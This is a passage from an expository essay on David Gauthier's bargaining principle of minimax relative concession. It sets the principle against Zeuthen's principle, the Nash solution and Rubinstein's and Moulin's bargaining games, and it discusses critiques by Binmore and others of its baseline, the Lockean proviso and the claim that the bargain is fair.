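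Gauthier stated the premise most openly in 1979: "the policy which is rational for me is rational for everyone". If it were not rational for me to concede as much as *c*, it would not be rational for anyone else either. But no agreement is possible unless someone concedes at least *c*, so rational people could never agree, even though they would all gain from agreeing. Gauthier concludes that it must be rational for me to concede *c*. It cannot be rational for me to concede more, since the parties can agree without anyone conceding more.

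Gauthier expects everyone to have the same policy because everyone faces the same kind of problem. In many situations, people do worse by acting separately than they could by acting together, and their partners and circumstances vary. A policy for all these situations cannot depend on the details of any one of them. Agreements will differ in content because people have different abilities and preferences, but he thinks the form of a rational agreement must always be the same.

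This rules out some special pleading. The first party cannot say that a concession of one third is reasonable for the second party but too large for itself, unless it can point to a relevant difference between them. Gauthier's account leaves few such differences, because both parties have full information and any advantage held by one party already affects the baseline or the claims.

But equal rationality does not imply that parties must give up equal fractions of their claims. They could follow the same policy and still make unequal concessions if it were based on comparing something else. Economists already had such a policy when Gauthier wrote.

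### Zeuthen's principle

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930 that the next concession in a negotiation comes from the party that is less willing to risk a breakdown. Suppose each side has made a proposal. A party can accept the other side's proposal, or it can hold out for its own and risk ending up at its baseline. If the probability of a breakdown is *p*, holding out has an expected utility of (1 − *p*) × own proposal + *p* × baseline. This is better than giving in as long as *p* is smaller than

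(own proposal − other side's proposal) / (own proposal − baseline),

with everything measured in that party's utility. The numerator is what the party loses by conceding and the denominator is what it loses in a deadlock. Whichever party has the smaller ratio concedes next.

Here is how a negotiation might go in the four-corner example.

| First party proposes | Second party proposes | First party's ratio | Second party's ratio | Who concedes |
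|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | (3, 4.5) | 0.67 | 0.78 | First |
| (8, 2) | (3, 4.5) | 0.63 | 0.56 | Second |
| (8, 2) | (4, 4.33) | 0.50 | 0.54 | First |
| (7, 3) | (4, 4.33) | 0.43 | 0.31 | Second |
| (7, 3) | (6, 4) | 0.14 | 0.25 | First |

The first party then accepts (6, 4), which is the Nash solution. To see why, suppose the first party proposes (*x*₁, *x*₂) and the second proposes (*y*₁, *y*₂), both measured as gains over the baseline. The first party's ratio is 1 − *y*₁/*x*₁ and the second party's is 1 − *x*₂/*y*₂. The first party's ratio is smaller when *y*₁/*x*₁ > *x*₂/*y*₂, or equivalently when *y*₁*y*₂ > *x*₁*x*₂.

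So the party that concedes is always the one whose proposal has the smaller product of gains. It must concede again unless its new proposal has at least as large a product as the other side's. If the parties concede in small enough steps, they end up at the outcome with the largest product. Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, say that the model connects two kinds of bargaining theory, because it describes how each party behaves and leads to the solution that Nash derived from axioms.

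Gauthier's relative concession has almost the same form as Zeuthen's ratio, but it replaces the party's own proposal with the party's maximal claim, which stays fixed throughout the bargaining. A demand no longer affects Zeuthen's ratio once the party has withdrawn it.

Suppose the first party has come down to (6.67, 3.33) and the second is holding out for (6, 4). By Zeuthen's measure, the first party would lose 10 per cent of what it is asking for by giving in, and the second would lose about 17 per cent. The first party would lose the smaller share, so it concedes and they agree on (6, 4). By Gauthier's measure, the first party would concede 40 per cent by accepting the other's proposal, and the second would concede 33 per cent. If the party facing the smaller concession gives way, the second party concedes and they agree on (6.67, 3.33).

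Uzan-Milofsky presents Gauthier's rule as an application of Zeuthen's principle. Gauthier shares the general idea that the party facing the smaller relative concession should give way, but in *Bargaining and Justice* (1985) he argued against both Zeuthen's own model and Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives. The two are closely related. If withdrawn demands stop mattering, the final agreement does not depend on whether the outcomes demanded were ever available, which is what Nash's axiom requires.

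The parties in the two models also concede for different reasons. Zeuthen's bargainers get better terms by being more willing to risk a breakdown. Gauthier thinks it is irrational to risk a breakdown at all, so a party cannot gain a larger share by being willing to do so.

Harsanyi's defense of Zeuthen's principle is a problem for Gauthier because it also starts from equally rational parties. As Uzan-Milofsky explains, Harsanyi required each party to expect the others to be rational, and never to expect another party to make a concession that it would not make in that party's place. He added a few postulates and derived Zeuthen's principle and the Nash solution. Gauthier's premise that the parties are equally rational therefore gives no reason to prefer his rule to Nash's unless he can also show that rational parties would measure concessions from their maximal claims.

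### Why the bargain is also supposed to be fair

Gauthier wants the rule to be a principle of justice, so he also has to show that the bargain is fair. In the 1979 essay he starts from two ways an agreement can be unfair.

An agreement is unfair to someone if it denies her a benefit she could have had without making anyone else worse off. A fair agreement must therefore be Pareto-efficient. This is why the landlord should keep the whole rent, even though his tenants each get only half of what they wanted.

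It is also unfair to profit at another's expense. Gauthier says that I do this when I can get my share of the possible gain only if someone else accepts a smaller share than anyone needs to accept. At (7, 3), for example, the first party gets 70 per cent of its possible gain and the second gets 60 per cent, although they could have agreed on an outcome that gives each at least 67 per cent. To avoid this kind of unfairness, the parties should make the smallest relative gain as large as possible. That is the same as making the largest relative concession as small as possible, so the fair agreement is also the rational one. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier likewise concludes that rational bargaining and justice coincide.

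The coincidence is less impressive than it first appears, because Gauthier uses the same fractions in both arguments. Someone who thinks fairness concerns how much people gain, or how much they need, will not accept his definition of profiting at another's expense. But Gauthier can reply that he did not use this definition to show the bargain is rational. Uzan-Milofsky points out that in most of his writings up to 1979, Gauthier started with the principle about relative gains, partly in response to Rawls, and then tried to show it was rational. In *Morals by Agreement* he starts with the bargain. She thinks he changed the order to base the theory more firmly on rationality.

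Gauthier considered an agreement impartial if it was acceptable from the standpoint of every person involved. He objected that Harsanyi's approach of maximizing average utility treats people as passive recipients of goods. He thought an agreement binds people only if they take an active part in choosing it. Because the bargain is usually hypothetical, this means that each person would have had reason to accept it.

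When cooperation produces a single good that people can divide however they like, and no participant is replaceable, Gauthier's rule divides the surplus equally. Suppose a bank pays 4 per cent annual interest on deposits under $1,000 and 6 per cent on deposits of $1,000 or more. Dora has $400 and Eli has $600. Separately they would earn $16 and $24 a year, but with a joint deposit they would earn $60. Each gets half of the $20 surplus, so Dora ends up with $26 and Eli with $34.

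Eli might object that he put in more money. Gauthier would answer that the $24 in Eli's baseline already reflects his larger deposit, and that Eli could not have earned any of the extra $20 without Dora. When people cannot divide the benefits so freely, the rule compares what each person gets with what they could have claimed.

In the 1979 essay, Gauthier imagines people bargaining over the rule itself, in a single hypothetical agreement among all those who could do better by cooperating than by acting separately. They would agree on the principle for dividing the gains in all their later dealings, and so, he says, would bargain their way into the part of morality that concerns distributive justice.

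He does not claim that such a bargain can make up for an unfair start. If one party has improved its baseline by force or fraud, even an impartial division of the surplus will carry that advantage into the final outcome.

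## Does the argument for acceptance hold?

Gauthier asked whether rational bargaining has principles that apply in every context, as the principle of maximizing expected utility is supposed to. In *Social Contract II*, the game theorist Binmore (1988) answered that it does not. He shares Gauthier's aim of basing a social contract on self-interest, but he thinks the bargaining problem has no determinate answer until someone describes the negotiation. What rational people agree to depends on whether they can commit themselves to a demand, who can reply to whom, and how much they lose by delay.

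Binmore follows the Nash program, a method in game theory. The theorist writes the negotiation down as a game, in which offers, refusals and threats are moves, and then looks for an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies such that neither party could do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium outcome is the prediction. Nash's axioms are a shortcut, because they describe what the equilibrium outcomes of a certain class of games have in common. Binmore says the only issue, as with 2 + 2 = 4, is whether the result is accurate, not whether it is attractive.

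### The demand game

In Nash's own game, both parties simultaneously name the utility they want, and they do so only once. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get their baselines.

This settles very little if the parties know exactly which demands are compatible. In the four-corner example, they can reach any mixture of (0, 0), (10, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 5). Demands of 6.67 and 3.33 are in equilibrium, because a party that asked for more would get nothing and one that asked for less would get less. But so are demands of 6 and 4, 9 and 1, and every other efficient pair that leaves both parties something.

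Nash therefore assumed that the parties are slightly unsure where the limit lies. A demand of *x* is then worth *x* times the probability that it is compatible with the other party's demand. Near (6.67, 3.33), two demands are likely to clash if they add up to more than 10. If the first party raises its demand by 3 per cent, the total rises by 0.2, but the same percentage increase by the second party adds only 0.1. Each would gain 3 per cent, but the second party takes about half the extra risk. If the increase is barely worth the risk for the first party, it is well worth it for the second. The second party therefore asks for more, and the first has to ask for less.

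This continues until they reach (6, 4). Past that corner, the second party can gain one unit only if the first gives up six, so the first party takes the smaller risk by asking for more. The demands settle at or very near the corner, which is the Nash solution. The same reasoning works for any feasible set. In equilibrium, the same percentage increase must carry the same risk for both parties. On a smooth limit, this happens where a 1 per cent gain for one party means a 1 per cent loss for the other, which is also where the product of their gains is largest.

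Maximal claims do not affect which demands are best in the demand game. If every outcome that gives the first party more than 8 becomes unavailable, Gauthier's rule selects a different outcome, but the demands that were best before are still best. The change only makes some reckless demands more reckless. Binmore defends Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives on this ground, treating it as a property of the equilibria of such games rather than as a principle of collective reason.

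### Taking turns

The demand game assumes that parties can bind themselves to a demand. Binmore finds this hard to justify, since announcing a commitment doesn't make it binding unless something enforces it. Without commitment, the order of moves matters. If one party makes an offer that the other can only take or leave, the first can keep almost everything. The second might threaten to refuse a low offer, but the threat is not credible because she would lose by carrying it out. To rule out such threats, game theorists look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the parties' strategies remain in equilibrium at every point the game could reach.

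In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analyzed a game in which the second party can reply. The parties take turns making proposals until one accepts, and every delay makes a deal worth less. Suppose that each round of delay takes 10 per cent off both parties' utilities in the four-corner example. The first party should offer the second just what it could get by refusing and making its own proposal a round later. The second party reasons in the same way on its turn, and only one pair of proposals satisfies both conditions. The first party proposes (6.36, 3.64), which gives the second 90 per cent of the 4.05 it would get under its own proposal of (5.72, 4.05). The second party's proposal would likewise give the first 90 per cent of 6.36.

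The product of the gains is the same in both proposals. If a round of delay reduces each party's gain by only 1 per cent, the proposals become (6.04, 3.96) and (5.98, 4.00), and both approach the Nash solution of (6, 4) as the rounds get shorter. The parties reach this outcome without a referee or any power to commit themselves.

This result holds only if the parties are equally patient. If delay reduces the second party's utility twice as fast as the first's, the outcome approaches (6.67, 3.33). If delay reduces it three times as fast, the outcome approaches (7.5, 2.5). Gauthier's rule also selects (6.67, 3.33), but only by coincidence, since neither party in this game compares relative concessions.

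Binmore also considers a version in which each party loses a fixed amount of utility per round instead of a percentage. The parties then reach the outcome with the largest total utility, if we measure each party's utility in units of its own loss per round. Each of these changes can alter what rational parties agree to without affecting the feasible set.

### A game that leads to Gauthier's outcome

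In 1984 the economist Hervé Moulin designed a game whose equilibrium is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Each party first bids a probability, and the higher bidder proposes an outcome. If the other party accepts, they have a deal. If she refuses, she can make a counter-proposal, and a referee holds a lottery that puts it into effect with the probability the higher bidder named. If the counter-proposal loses the lottery, both parties get their baselines.

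A party that refuses can ask for its maximal claim in the counter-proposal. A bid of one half therefore obliges the winner to offer the other party half of its claim. If the first party wins with that bid in the four-corner example, it offers 2.5 and keeps 7.5. The second party would rather win with a bid of 0.51, since it would then offer 5.1 and keep 4.15 instead of receiving 2.5. The parties outbid each other until winning is no better than losing, which happens at two thirds. Whoever wins then offers two thirds of the other's claim and keeps two thirds of its own, so they agree on (6.67, 3.33).

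In Binmore's summary of the game, the lottery also applies when the other party accepts the first proposal. That cannot be right, because refusing would then carry no extra risk, so the loser of the auction would refuse anything less than its full claim. The game leads to equal relative gains only if the lottery comes after a refusal.

His objection does not depend on this detail. He asks who organized the auction, where the referee came from and what makes the parties obey the rules. These questions do not arise in Rubinstein's game when the rounds are very short, because going first then gives almost no advantage and nobody has an obvious motive to cheat. Moulin's game needs someone to enforce it, and a theory meant to explain why people accept rules cannot assume an enforcer.

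Gauthier could reply that his contract is hypothetical, so the theorist may choose the circumstances and assume that the bargainers are not impatient. It would be odd if someone's share of the benefits of society depended on how well she could stand waiting, so this is a fair criticism of Rubinstein's game as a model of the social contract. But removing impatience also removes the pressure to settle, and it does not lead the parties to Gauthier's rule. A theorist who may choose the circumstances could choose Moulin's auction or Nash's demand game, and would need a further reason to prefer one of them.

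In *Rational cooperation*, McClennen objects that the bargaining theory of Nash and Harsanyi grafts cooperation onto a theory of non-cooperative interaction, and he doubts that people who reason this way can fully realize their mutual gains. But his objection does not support Gauthier's rule either, because his own theory selects the most egalitarian of the efficient outcomes, which he considers a version of Rawls's view of justice.

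### From equal rationality to equal concessions

Gauthier's derivation relies on the premise that equally rational people will match one another's relative concessions. Binmore argues that the word "concession" changes its meaning. At first it means only the fraction in Gauthier's formula, and it is trivially true that someone who wants more utility wants this fraction to be small. Later it means something a person does in a negotiation, which any other rational person would also do in the same position.

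Plausibly, no rational person expects another to do what he would not do himself in *identical* circumstances. But bargainers rarely face identical circumstances, so Gauthier has to extend the principle to *equivalent* ones. He seems to count two parties' circumstances as equivalent whenever they choose from the same range of relative concessions, whatever else differs. Binmore finds no defense of this in the book.

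In the four-corner example, equal concessions have very different effects. At (6.67, 3.33), if the first party gives up another 1 per cent of its maximal claim, the second gains 2 per cent of its own. If the second gives up 1 per cent, the first gains only half a per cent. Both choose a fraction between 0 and 1, but the first party's concession does four times as much for the other side. Someone could accept that the two parties are equally rational and still expect the first to concede more.

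Gauthier can answer that his bargainers do not care about one another, so the first party has no reason to give up more because the second would gain so much. This is a good answer to anyone who appeals to sympathy, but in the demand game the difference in their gains matters even without it. The second party asks for more because it can do so with less risk, and the first party asks for less because it knows this.

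### Claims that nobody expects to receive

Both parties know from the start that they will not get their maximal claims. They also know each other's utilities, so they learn nothing from announcing those claims. Binmore sees no reason why this first stage should influence the second. If the parties then name their concessions simultaneously, they are playing the demand game, and the claims are irrelevant.

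A defender of Gauthier might say that the claims serve to measure concessions, not to convey information. People have to judge the size of a concession against something, and the most they could have had is an obvious choice. But other measures also avoid comparing one person's utility with another's. The parties could toss a coin to decide whose maximal claim to satisfy, which would give each an expected gain of half their maximal claim. They might therefore think it unreasonable for either to claim so much that the other gets less than that.

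In the four-corner example, this would lower the first party's claim from 10 to 7.5 and the second's from 5 to 4.17. With these claims, the minimax relative concession is about 14 per cent, at (6.43, 3.57). Gauthier's other conditions then lead to this outcome by the same steps as before. The premise that the parties are equally rational cannot determine which claims they should start from.

Binmore rejects the usual argument for Kalai and Smorodinsky's monotonicity axiom, which might otherwise supply the missing reason for using maximal claims. The argument is that a party's bargaining position improves when the other side's demands leave more for that party than before. Binmore replies that this is false in general, because a party can lose from such a change in both Nash's game and Rubinstein's. The technical improvement to the four-corner example is such a change, and it leaves the second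 party worse off if both are equally patient. This may be unfair to the second party, but that is a different objection.

### Is fairness already in the premises?

Uzan-Milofsky thinks Gauthier's bargain is fair because of what he assumes about the bargainers. She argues that his assumptions give them roughly equal bargaining power, and that they behave as if they were already constrained maximizers. People who simply maximize their own utility would instead bluff, make threats and hold out for better terms. If she is right, the argument is circular, because constrained maximizers need the rule to identify fair agreements.

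The treatment of threats is her best evidence. Gauthier dismisses threats like Matthew's because rational people would never carry them out. Binmore answers that rational people reach an agreement and so don't carry out their threats, but what they agree on depends on what would have happened otherwise. A theorist must explain why a threat is credible, but cannot dismiss it just because it is never carried out.

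Brian Barry, whose argument Uzan-Milofsky follows, adds that every bargaining solution assumes rational people will refuse offers they find inadequate, even ones better than their baselines. If holding out is irrational, nothing determines where the bargain ends. Gauthier also wrote that a community of rational persons would prohibit threats because they do not promote mutual advantage. That may be a good reason for a community to ban threats, but it doesn't show that an individual would lose by making one.

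The charge of hidden fairness does not apply to all of Gauthier's assumptions. Game theorists commonly assume full information and equal rationality too. Binmore accepts both, and remarks that his kind of analysis treats a chimpanzee playing chess exactly like the champion Alekhine. Even when his bargainers are also equally patient, they do not reach Gauthier's outcome. But the assumption that each party will match the others' relative concessions does carry a view about fairness. It seems obvious to someone who already thinks that people should get equal shares of their possible gains.

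The philosopher Jean Hampton made a similar point about the whole method, arguing that people with other intuitions about fairness could just as easily imagine contractors who share theirs, and that "such imagining hardly counts as proof". According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier replied that the defense of his rule rests on an analysis of rational bargaining, not on moral intuitions. His defense therefore depended on the analysis that game theorists were disputing.

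The philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested another explanation for matching, one that does not involve fairness. People might choose Gauthier's outcome just because it is the most salient one and they expect others to choose it. If parties in the demand game have no uncertainty, every efficient division is an equilibrium, so they need something like salience to settle on one. Gauthier himself gave an account in 1975 of how rational players coordinate on focal points. Sugden discusses it in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, and finds that Gauthier's later idea of constrained maximization resembles other theorists' accounts of coordination. But Harman pointed out that salience is psychological, and that what stands out to one person may not stand out to another. An equal split of the money may stand out more than equal fractions of possible gains in utility.

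### Coalitions and large societies

With more than two parties, some can make a deal that leaves others out. Hampton objected that what is rational for a person to accept depends on what they could get in other coalitions, not only on what they could get alone.

Suppose Fay, Gus and Hal can earn $100,000 together and any two of them can earn $90,000. If they split the money equally, each gets about $33,300, but any two could leave the third out and take $45,000 each. No other split solves the problem, because every pair would need at least $90,000 between them, which would require a total of $135,000. Limiting claims to what each person adds does not help, because each adds only $10,000 to what the other two can earn. Their claims then come to $30,000, and the rule does not determine who gets the other $70,000.

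Uzan-Milofsky reports that Gauthier admitted that identifying the right groups and each person's contribution could be difficult. He still saw no reason to doubt that people could apply the rule in several stages and reach a satisfactory result. The case of the three earners is a reason to doubt it, because any two of them can do better than whatever the final stage assigns them.

Uzan-Milofsky summarizes other difficulties that Hardin raised for large societies. The rule ignores the burdens of cooperation, and the more people take part, the harder it is to tell what each has contributed. Very few people could make the others worse off by leaving. This last difficulty is the most serious for Gauthier's derivation, which assumes that every party's consent is worth a concession. If Hal's leaving would not make the others worse off, they have no self-interested reason to concede anything to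 keep him.

Gauthier's best reply is that the contract is a test for judging practices, so it need not match the bargaining power people actually have. The rule could still be a good standard for a large society. But he would then have to give up the idea that people would accept the rule because they need one another's cooperation.

### What Gauthier gave up

In his replies of the late 1980s, Gauthier defended the rule against almost all of these objections. He first conceded a point about the rule's form. In 1991, Wulf Gaertner and Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert showed that leximin should replace it for more than two parties, and Gauthier accepted that the rule needed "at least some modification".

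By 1993 Gauthier had stopped defending the rule as an account of bargaining. According to Uzan-Milofsky, he changed his mind after hearing Rubinstein speak at a conference. Gauthier wrote that the non-cooperative approach undercut what he had said about bargaining in *Morals by Agreement*. He thought that anyone who still wanted to defend the rule as a bargaining outcome would have to show that it coincides with the Nash solution in the circumstances of the social contract.

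The two rules agree in some simple cases. If two people divide a sum of money that either could claim in full, and every dollar is worth the same to each of them, both rules give each person half. In the tenants' case, both select the even lottery for the room. But they differ in the four-corner example and in the case of the factory owner close to bankruptcy, where minimax relative concession gives her $38,200 of the $100,000 surplus and the Nash solution only $33,300. To complete the defense, Gauthier would have to explain why the social contract is more like the cases where the rules agree than the cases where they differ.

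Gauthier later rejected the orthodox theory of rational choice itself. In *Rational Deliberation*, a volume of his selected writings, he defends a version of that theory in some of the early essays, but in the late ones he calls it "mistaken" and proposes to replace it with one based on Pareto-optimality and cooperation. He presents the new view in *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), which considers interactions where each person's best reply to the others leads to a result that is worse for everyone than some alternative. He argues that rational people would instead cooperate to bring about an agreed, efficient outcome, on terms set by a social contract.

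In *Twenty-Five On*, also from 2013, Gauthier calls his principle of distribution "maximin proportionate gain". This is his new name for "maximin relative benefit", so the rule still selects the same outcomes as minimax relative concession.

Gauthier's contractors now look for common principles as equals and do not try to profit from their bargaining power, so he no longer derives the rule from the way self-interested people make claims and concessions. But aiming for a Pareto-efficient outcome does not lead to the rule either, because (6, 4) and (9, 1) are efficient too. Gauthier chooses among the efficient outcomes by appealing to fairness.

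The philosopher Michael Moehler agrees that orthodox rational choice theory cannot justify the principle, according to the abstract in Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on Rational Choice Theory*. He thinks the orthodox approach is still useful, but that it supports a rival principle for societies whose members disagree deeply about morality.

### A prediction or a proposal about fairness

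Minimax relative concession fails as a general prediction of what self-interested bargainers would accept. They reach its outcome if the bargaining procedure happens to favor it, as Moulin's does, or if the feasible set has a suitable shape. Gauthier's later writings support reading the rule instead as a proposal for how people who want fair terms should divide their gains.

That proposal also faces an objection from Binmore. He holds that ethical decisions require comparing different people's units of utility, and concludes that the Nash solution has no merit as an ethical idea because it rules out such comparisons. Gauthier's rule excludes them too. To show how easily an outcome can be made to look fair, Binmore sets each party's utility at 0 at the baseline and 1 at the Nash solution. Both parties then gain one unit, so the Nash solution seems to treat them equally. The same scaling would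 work for any outcome that leaves both better off.

Gauthier at least sets the 1 on his scale at the maximal claim rather than at the outcome he wants to defend. His supporters can also point to the results on minimal equity, which favor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution over other scale-free compromises for two parties. Someone who wants to treat the other party fairly but can't compare their utilities can reasonably find this persuasive. But a first party that can get 7.5 because it is three times as patient as the second has no such reason to settle for 6.67, unless it already cares about fairness.

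## From what baseline are concessions measured?

A party with no interest in fairness could accept minimax relative concession and still get better terms by changing the baseline. If the first party in the four-corner example can secure a utility of 4 by force and leave the second with nothing, the baseline becomes (4, 0) instead of (0, 0). The first party's maximal claim is still 10, but the second's falls from 5 to 4.33, the most it can get without pushing the first below 4. The line of equal relative gains now runs from (4, 0) to (10, 4.33) and leaves the feasible set at (7.48, 2.52), where each party makes a relative concession of 42 per cent. From the old baseline, the rule selected (6.67, 3.33).

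The rule divides only what lies above the baseline, so the first party keeps its 4 and the second party receives 0.82 less. About a quarter of that loss comes from the second party's lower claim, since with a claim of 5 it would have received 2.73.

The choice between bargaining rules matters less here. From the old baseline, the second party gets 4 under the Nash solution, 0.67 more than under Gauthier's rule. From the new baseline, the Nash solution is (7, 3), and the difference is only 0.48.

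### Four candidates

Suppose Ida and Jon own neighboring farms. By working together they could earn $60,000 a year and divide it however they like. If every dollar is worth the same to each of them, the rule gives each their baseline plus half the surplus. But there are at least four ways to set the baseline:

- **Absence.** Without the other in the valley, each would earn $20,000.
- **Non-agreement.** If they fail to agree, life goes on as now. The law lets Ida charge Jon $4,000 a year for using the only road, which crosses her land.
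- **Unrestrained conflict.** Without any law, Ida would raid Jon's harvest and he would pay for guards.
- **Threat point.** Each would do the other as much damage as possible.

| Baseline | Ida without a deal | Jon without a deal | Ida with a deal | Jon with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | $20,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Non-agreement | $24,000 | $16,000 | $34,000 | $26,000 |
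| Unrestrained conflict | $26,000 | $10,000 | $38,000 | $22,000 |
| Threat point | $18,000 | $0 | $39,000 | $21,000 |

Both make a relative concession of one half in every row, yet Jon's income varies by $9,000. Ida would be worse off at the threat point than in ordinary conflict, but she gets better terms when concessions are measured from it because Jon would suffer even more there.

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes started his social contract from a conflict of the third kind. The economist James Buchanan used a similar baseline, the "natural distribution", which is what people hold once each has settled how much effort to spend on taking from others and defending against them. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of his 1975 book *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan refuses to assume that people are naturally equal, and he expects differences in their tastes and capacities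 to affect both the starting position and the rights that emerge from the contract. This baseline has a practical advantage, because anyone the contract leaves below it would do better to go back to fighting. Gauthier objects, in a passage Lehning quotes, that the natural distribution represents "the effects of power".

Harsanyi used the threat point as the baseline. Gauthier rejects both it and Buchanan's baseline because they let people profit from making others worse off. In a note to *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers*, David Braybrooke remarks that Gauthier also treats a threat as spurious if carrying it out would hurt the threatener even slightly. Ida's threat to burn Jon's harvest would therefore be spurious if the fire also harmed her.

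### The Lockean proviso

John Locke held that people who take land or goods out of common use must leave "enough, and as good" for others. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick interpreted this to mean that taking something unowned must not make others worse off. Gauthier extended Nozick's version from property to interaction in general, which led him to ban bettering one's own position by worsening another's.

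Gauthier judges whether I have worsened your situation by comparing it with what you could have expected in my absence. If you fall into a river and I ignore you, you are no worse off than if I had not come along, but you are worse off if I push you in. The proviso therefore forbids pushing people in but does not require rescuing them. It also allows me to worsen your situation if that is the only way to avoid worsening my own.

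Ida's toll violates the proviso because Jon would use the road for free if she weren't there, and she has nobody else to charge. Her raids violate it for the same reason. If we remove the gains from the toll and the raids, the bargain starts at $20,000 each.

Gauthier also derives rights from the comparison with absence. If I were alone, I could use my own body and abilities but not yours. So when you are around, I do not better my situation by continuing to use my own, but I do by using yours. He concludes that each person has an exclusive right to their own body and abilities, and a right to full compensation when someone else takes the fruits of their labor. Full compensation leaves them with no net loss of utility, and it can be less than a market would have paid.

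His argument for private property in land is more controversial. He argues that someone may fence off common land if everyone else ends up at least as well off as before. Suppose two people each get 10 from common land. One of them fences it off and farms it so much better that it yields 30, then pays the other 12 to work there and keeps 18. This satisfies the proviso, since the worker had only 10 before.

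The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued against Nozick that continued common use is not the only alternative worth considering. The worker could have had the 18 by building the fence first. If the two had owned the land jointly, neither could have fenced it without the other's consent, and an even split of the gain would have given each 15.

Lehning applies Cohen's objection to Gauthier. Gauthier had compared the person who gets there first to the winner of a race, who does not take advantage of the other runners. Lehning thinks the comparison fails because real-life competitors are so badly matched. He also points out that Gauthier accepts a limit of equal shares for a world in which all goods are in fixed supply. The supply of land is more or less fixed, so Lehning argues that Gauthier should have given everyone an equal share of it at the start.

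### The masters and the slaves

Gauthier defends the proviso with a parable about a society of masters and slaves. The masters live off the slaves' work but spend heavily on coercion, and the slaves suffer from it. One master sees that both sides would gain if the masters stopped using coercion and the slaves served voluntarily, so he proposes a bargain in which everyone shares the savings.

A numerical example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a slave produces 50 units of goods. Her master spends 15 on guards, gives her 10 to live on and keeps 25. Beatings harm her by the equivalent of 5 units, which leaves her with 5. Without guards or beatings, there would be 50 to divide. The baseline is 25 for the master and 5 for the slave, so the surplus is 20. The rule splits it equally, giving the master 35 and the slave 15.

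Both do better than before. But suppose that the slave could produce 30 by working for herself. Once the guards have gone, she can get 15 by staying or 30 by leaving, so she leaves. In the parable, too, the freed slaves stop serving. The agreement looked good to the slave only compared with a baseline that the guards maintained, and that baseline ended when the guards were removed under the agreement.

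As Uzan-Milofsky explains, Gauthier thinks that an unfair starting point makes the whole process unfair and therefore rationally unstable. He accepts that cooperation without the proviso sometimes lasts, but he attributes this to ideology, entrenched historical factors or one side's better technology. He says all of these undermine the equal rationality on which an impartial morality depends.

The argument shows that a bargain from a coerced baseline needs continued coercion, but not that coercion is irrational for the masters. Suppose they keep a few guards in reserve, which uses up 3 units per slave. That leaves 47 units to divide, and the rule gives the master 33.5 and the slave 13.5. If the guards can bring her back, leaving would return her to 5, so she stays. Gauthier would rightly say that her service is still not voluntary, but a master who cares only about his own interests has no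 reason to mind.

### Why would the strong accept it?

The master would be much worse off under Gauthier's fair terms than under slavery. Suppose he could produce 10 by himself. From a baseline of absence, he and the former slave would start with 10 and 30, and an equal division of the remaining 10 would give them 15 and 35. Slavery gives him 25, so he would lose 10. In Gauthier's theory, as Lehning describes it, the prospect of mutual advantage brings rights into play, and this master has no such prospect.

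Gauthier has a better case when a party gains less by force. In the four-corner example, the first party can get 4 by force and 6.67 by bargaining from the fair baseline, so it prefers fair terms to fighting. If it could seize 8, it would rather fight. But even when force secures only 4, it would prefer to bargain from its coerced baseline and get 7.48.

Gauthier explains why it should not by appealing to how the second party is disposed to respond. As Uzan-Milofsky describes it, he distinguishes two kinds of cooperator. A broadly compliant person accepts any arrangement that is better for her than universal non-cooperation. A narrowly compliant person accepts only terms that are nearly fair and efficient. If the second party is broadly compliant, it will take 2.52 rather than nothing. If it is narrowly compliant and the first party knows this, the first party has to choose between 6.67 and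 the 4 it can get by force, so it does better to offer fair terms.

But the first party can also adopt a policy of refusing anything less than 7.48, so that the second party has to choose between 2.52 and nothing. The first party would give up 2.67 by rejecting fair terms, and the second would give up 2.52 by rejecting unfair ones. If a threat is spurious whenever carrying it out would hurt the threatener, both policies are spurious.

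Gauthier answers that among equally rational people, only narrow compliance is rational. The premise of equal rationality may not be enough to support this conclusion, because two equally rational parties can differ greatly in their ability to hurt each other. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, proposed what he calls a friendly amendment to the definition of narrow compliance, to solve a problem that Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman had found in it.

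### A moral premise?

The proviso restricts what people may do before they have agreed to anything, so it cannot be a product of their agreement. Gauthier says openly that rights are the starting point of the bargain, not its outcome. Lehning finds this odd in a theory called morals by agreement. He thinks the project would be stronger with two contracts, one to define the rights people start with and another to divide the cooperative surplus. But people bargaining over their rights would also need a baseline, so the first contract would raise the same problem.

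The philosopher Jan Narveson defends the single contract. He argues that any fully social agreement already includes ownership of one's natural endowment, because nobody can want anything without wanting others to respect that ownership. This explains why I want you to respect my abilities, but not why I should respect yours if I could profit from controlling them. Anthony Kronman, whom Lehning also quotes, thinks that arguments of this kind confuse possession with ownership. My talents are attached to me, but that does not give me a right to exclude others from their benefits.

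Gauthier's second argument is that an ideal actor who did not know which person she was would choose the proviso, because she would not risk being exploited. Lehning thinks that both of Gauthier's arguments beg the question. The second may show that the proviso is impartial, but it does little to show why the strong would accept it, since the masters know who they are.

Studtmann (2025), in *Justice as Optimific Bargaining*, makes the moral premise explicit. He starts from Rawls's complaint that bargaining solutions reward threats, and applies a moral rule that combines Kantian duty with utilitarian altruism. Under this rule, the parties choose the highest baselines they can and treat them as rights, which equalizes their bargaining power. He connects the result to Rawls's first principle of justice, which gives everyone the same basic liberties.

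If Ida and Jon had such rights, her power to raid his farm would no longer affect their bargain. But the reason for Ida to respect those rights is a moral one. Studtmann can rely on a moral reason because he does not claim to derive morality from self-interest alone. Gauthier does claim this, but self-interest supports his proviso only for parties who need willing cooperation and cannot get more by force than from fair terms, so for everyone else the proviso is a moral premise.

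### Absence or non-agreement?

The comparison with absence also requires knowing what people would have if they had never lived with others. Nobody knows this, since such people would have no language, no education and hardly any tools. Lehning quotes Barry, who did not see "the faintest chance" of establishing what each person would get without social cooperation. Rawls thought the comparison was either unknowable or irrelevant, because people are born into a society that is already cooperating. Annette Baier complained that the idea of absence itself was obscure.

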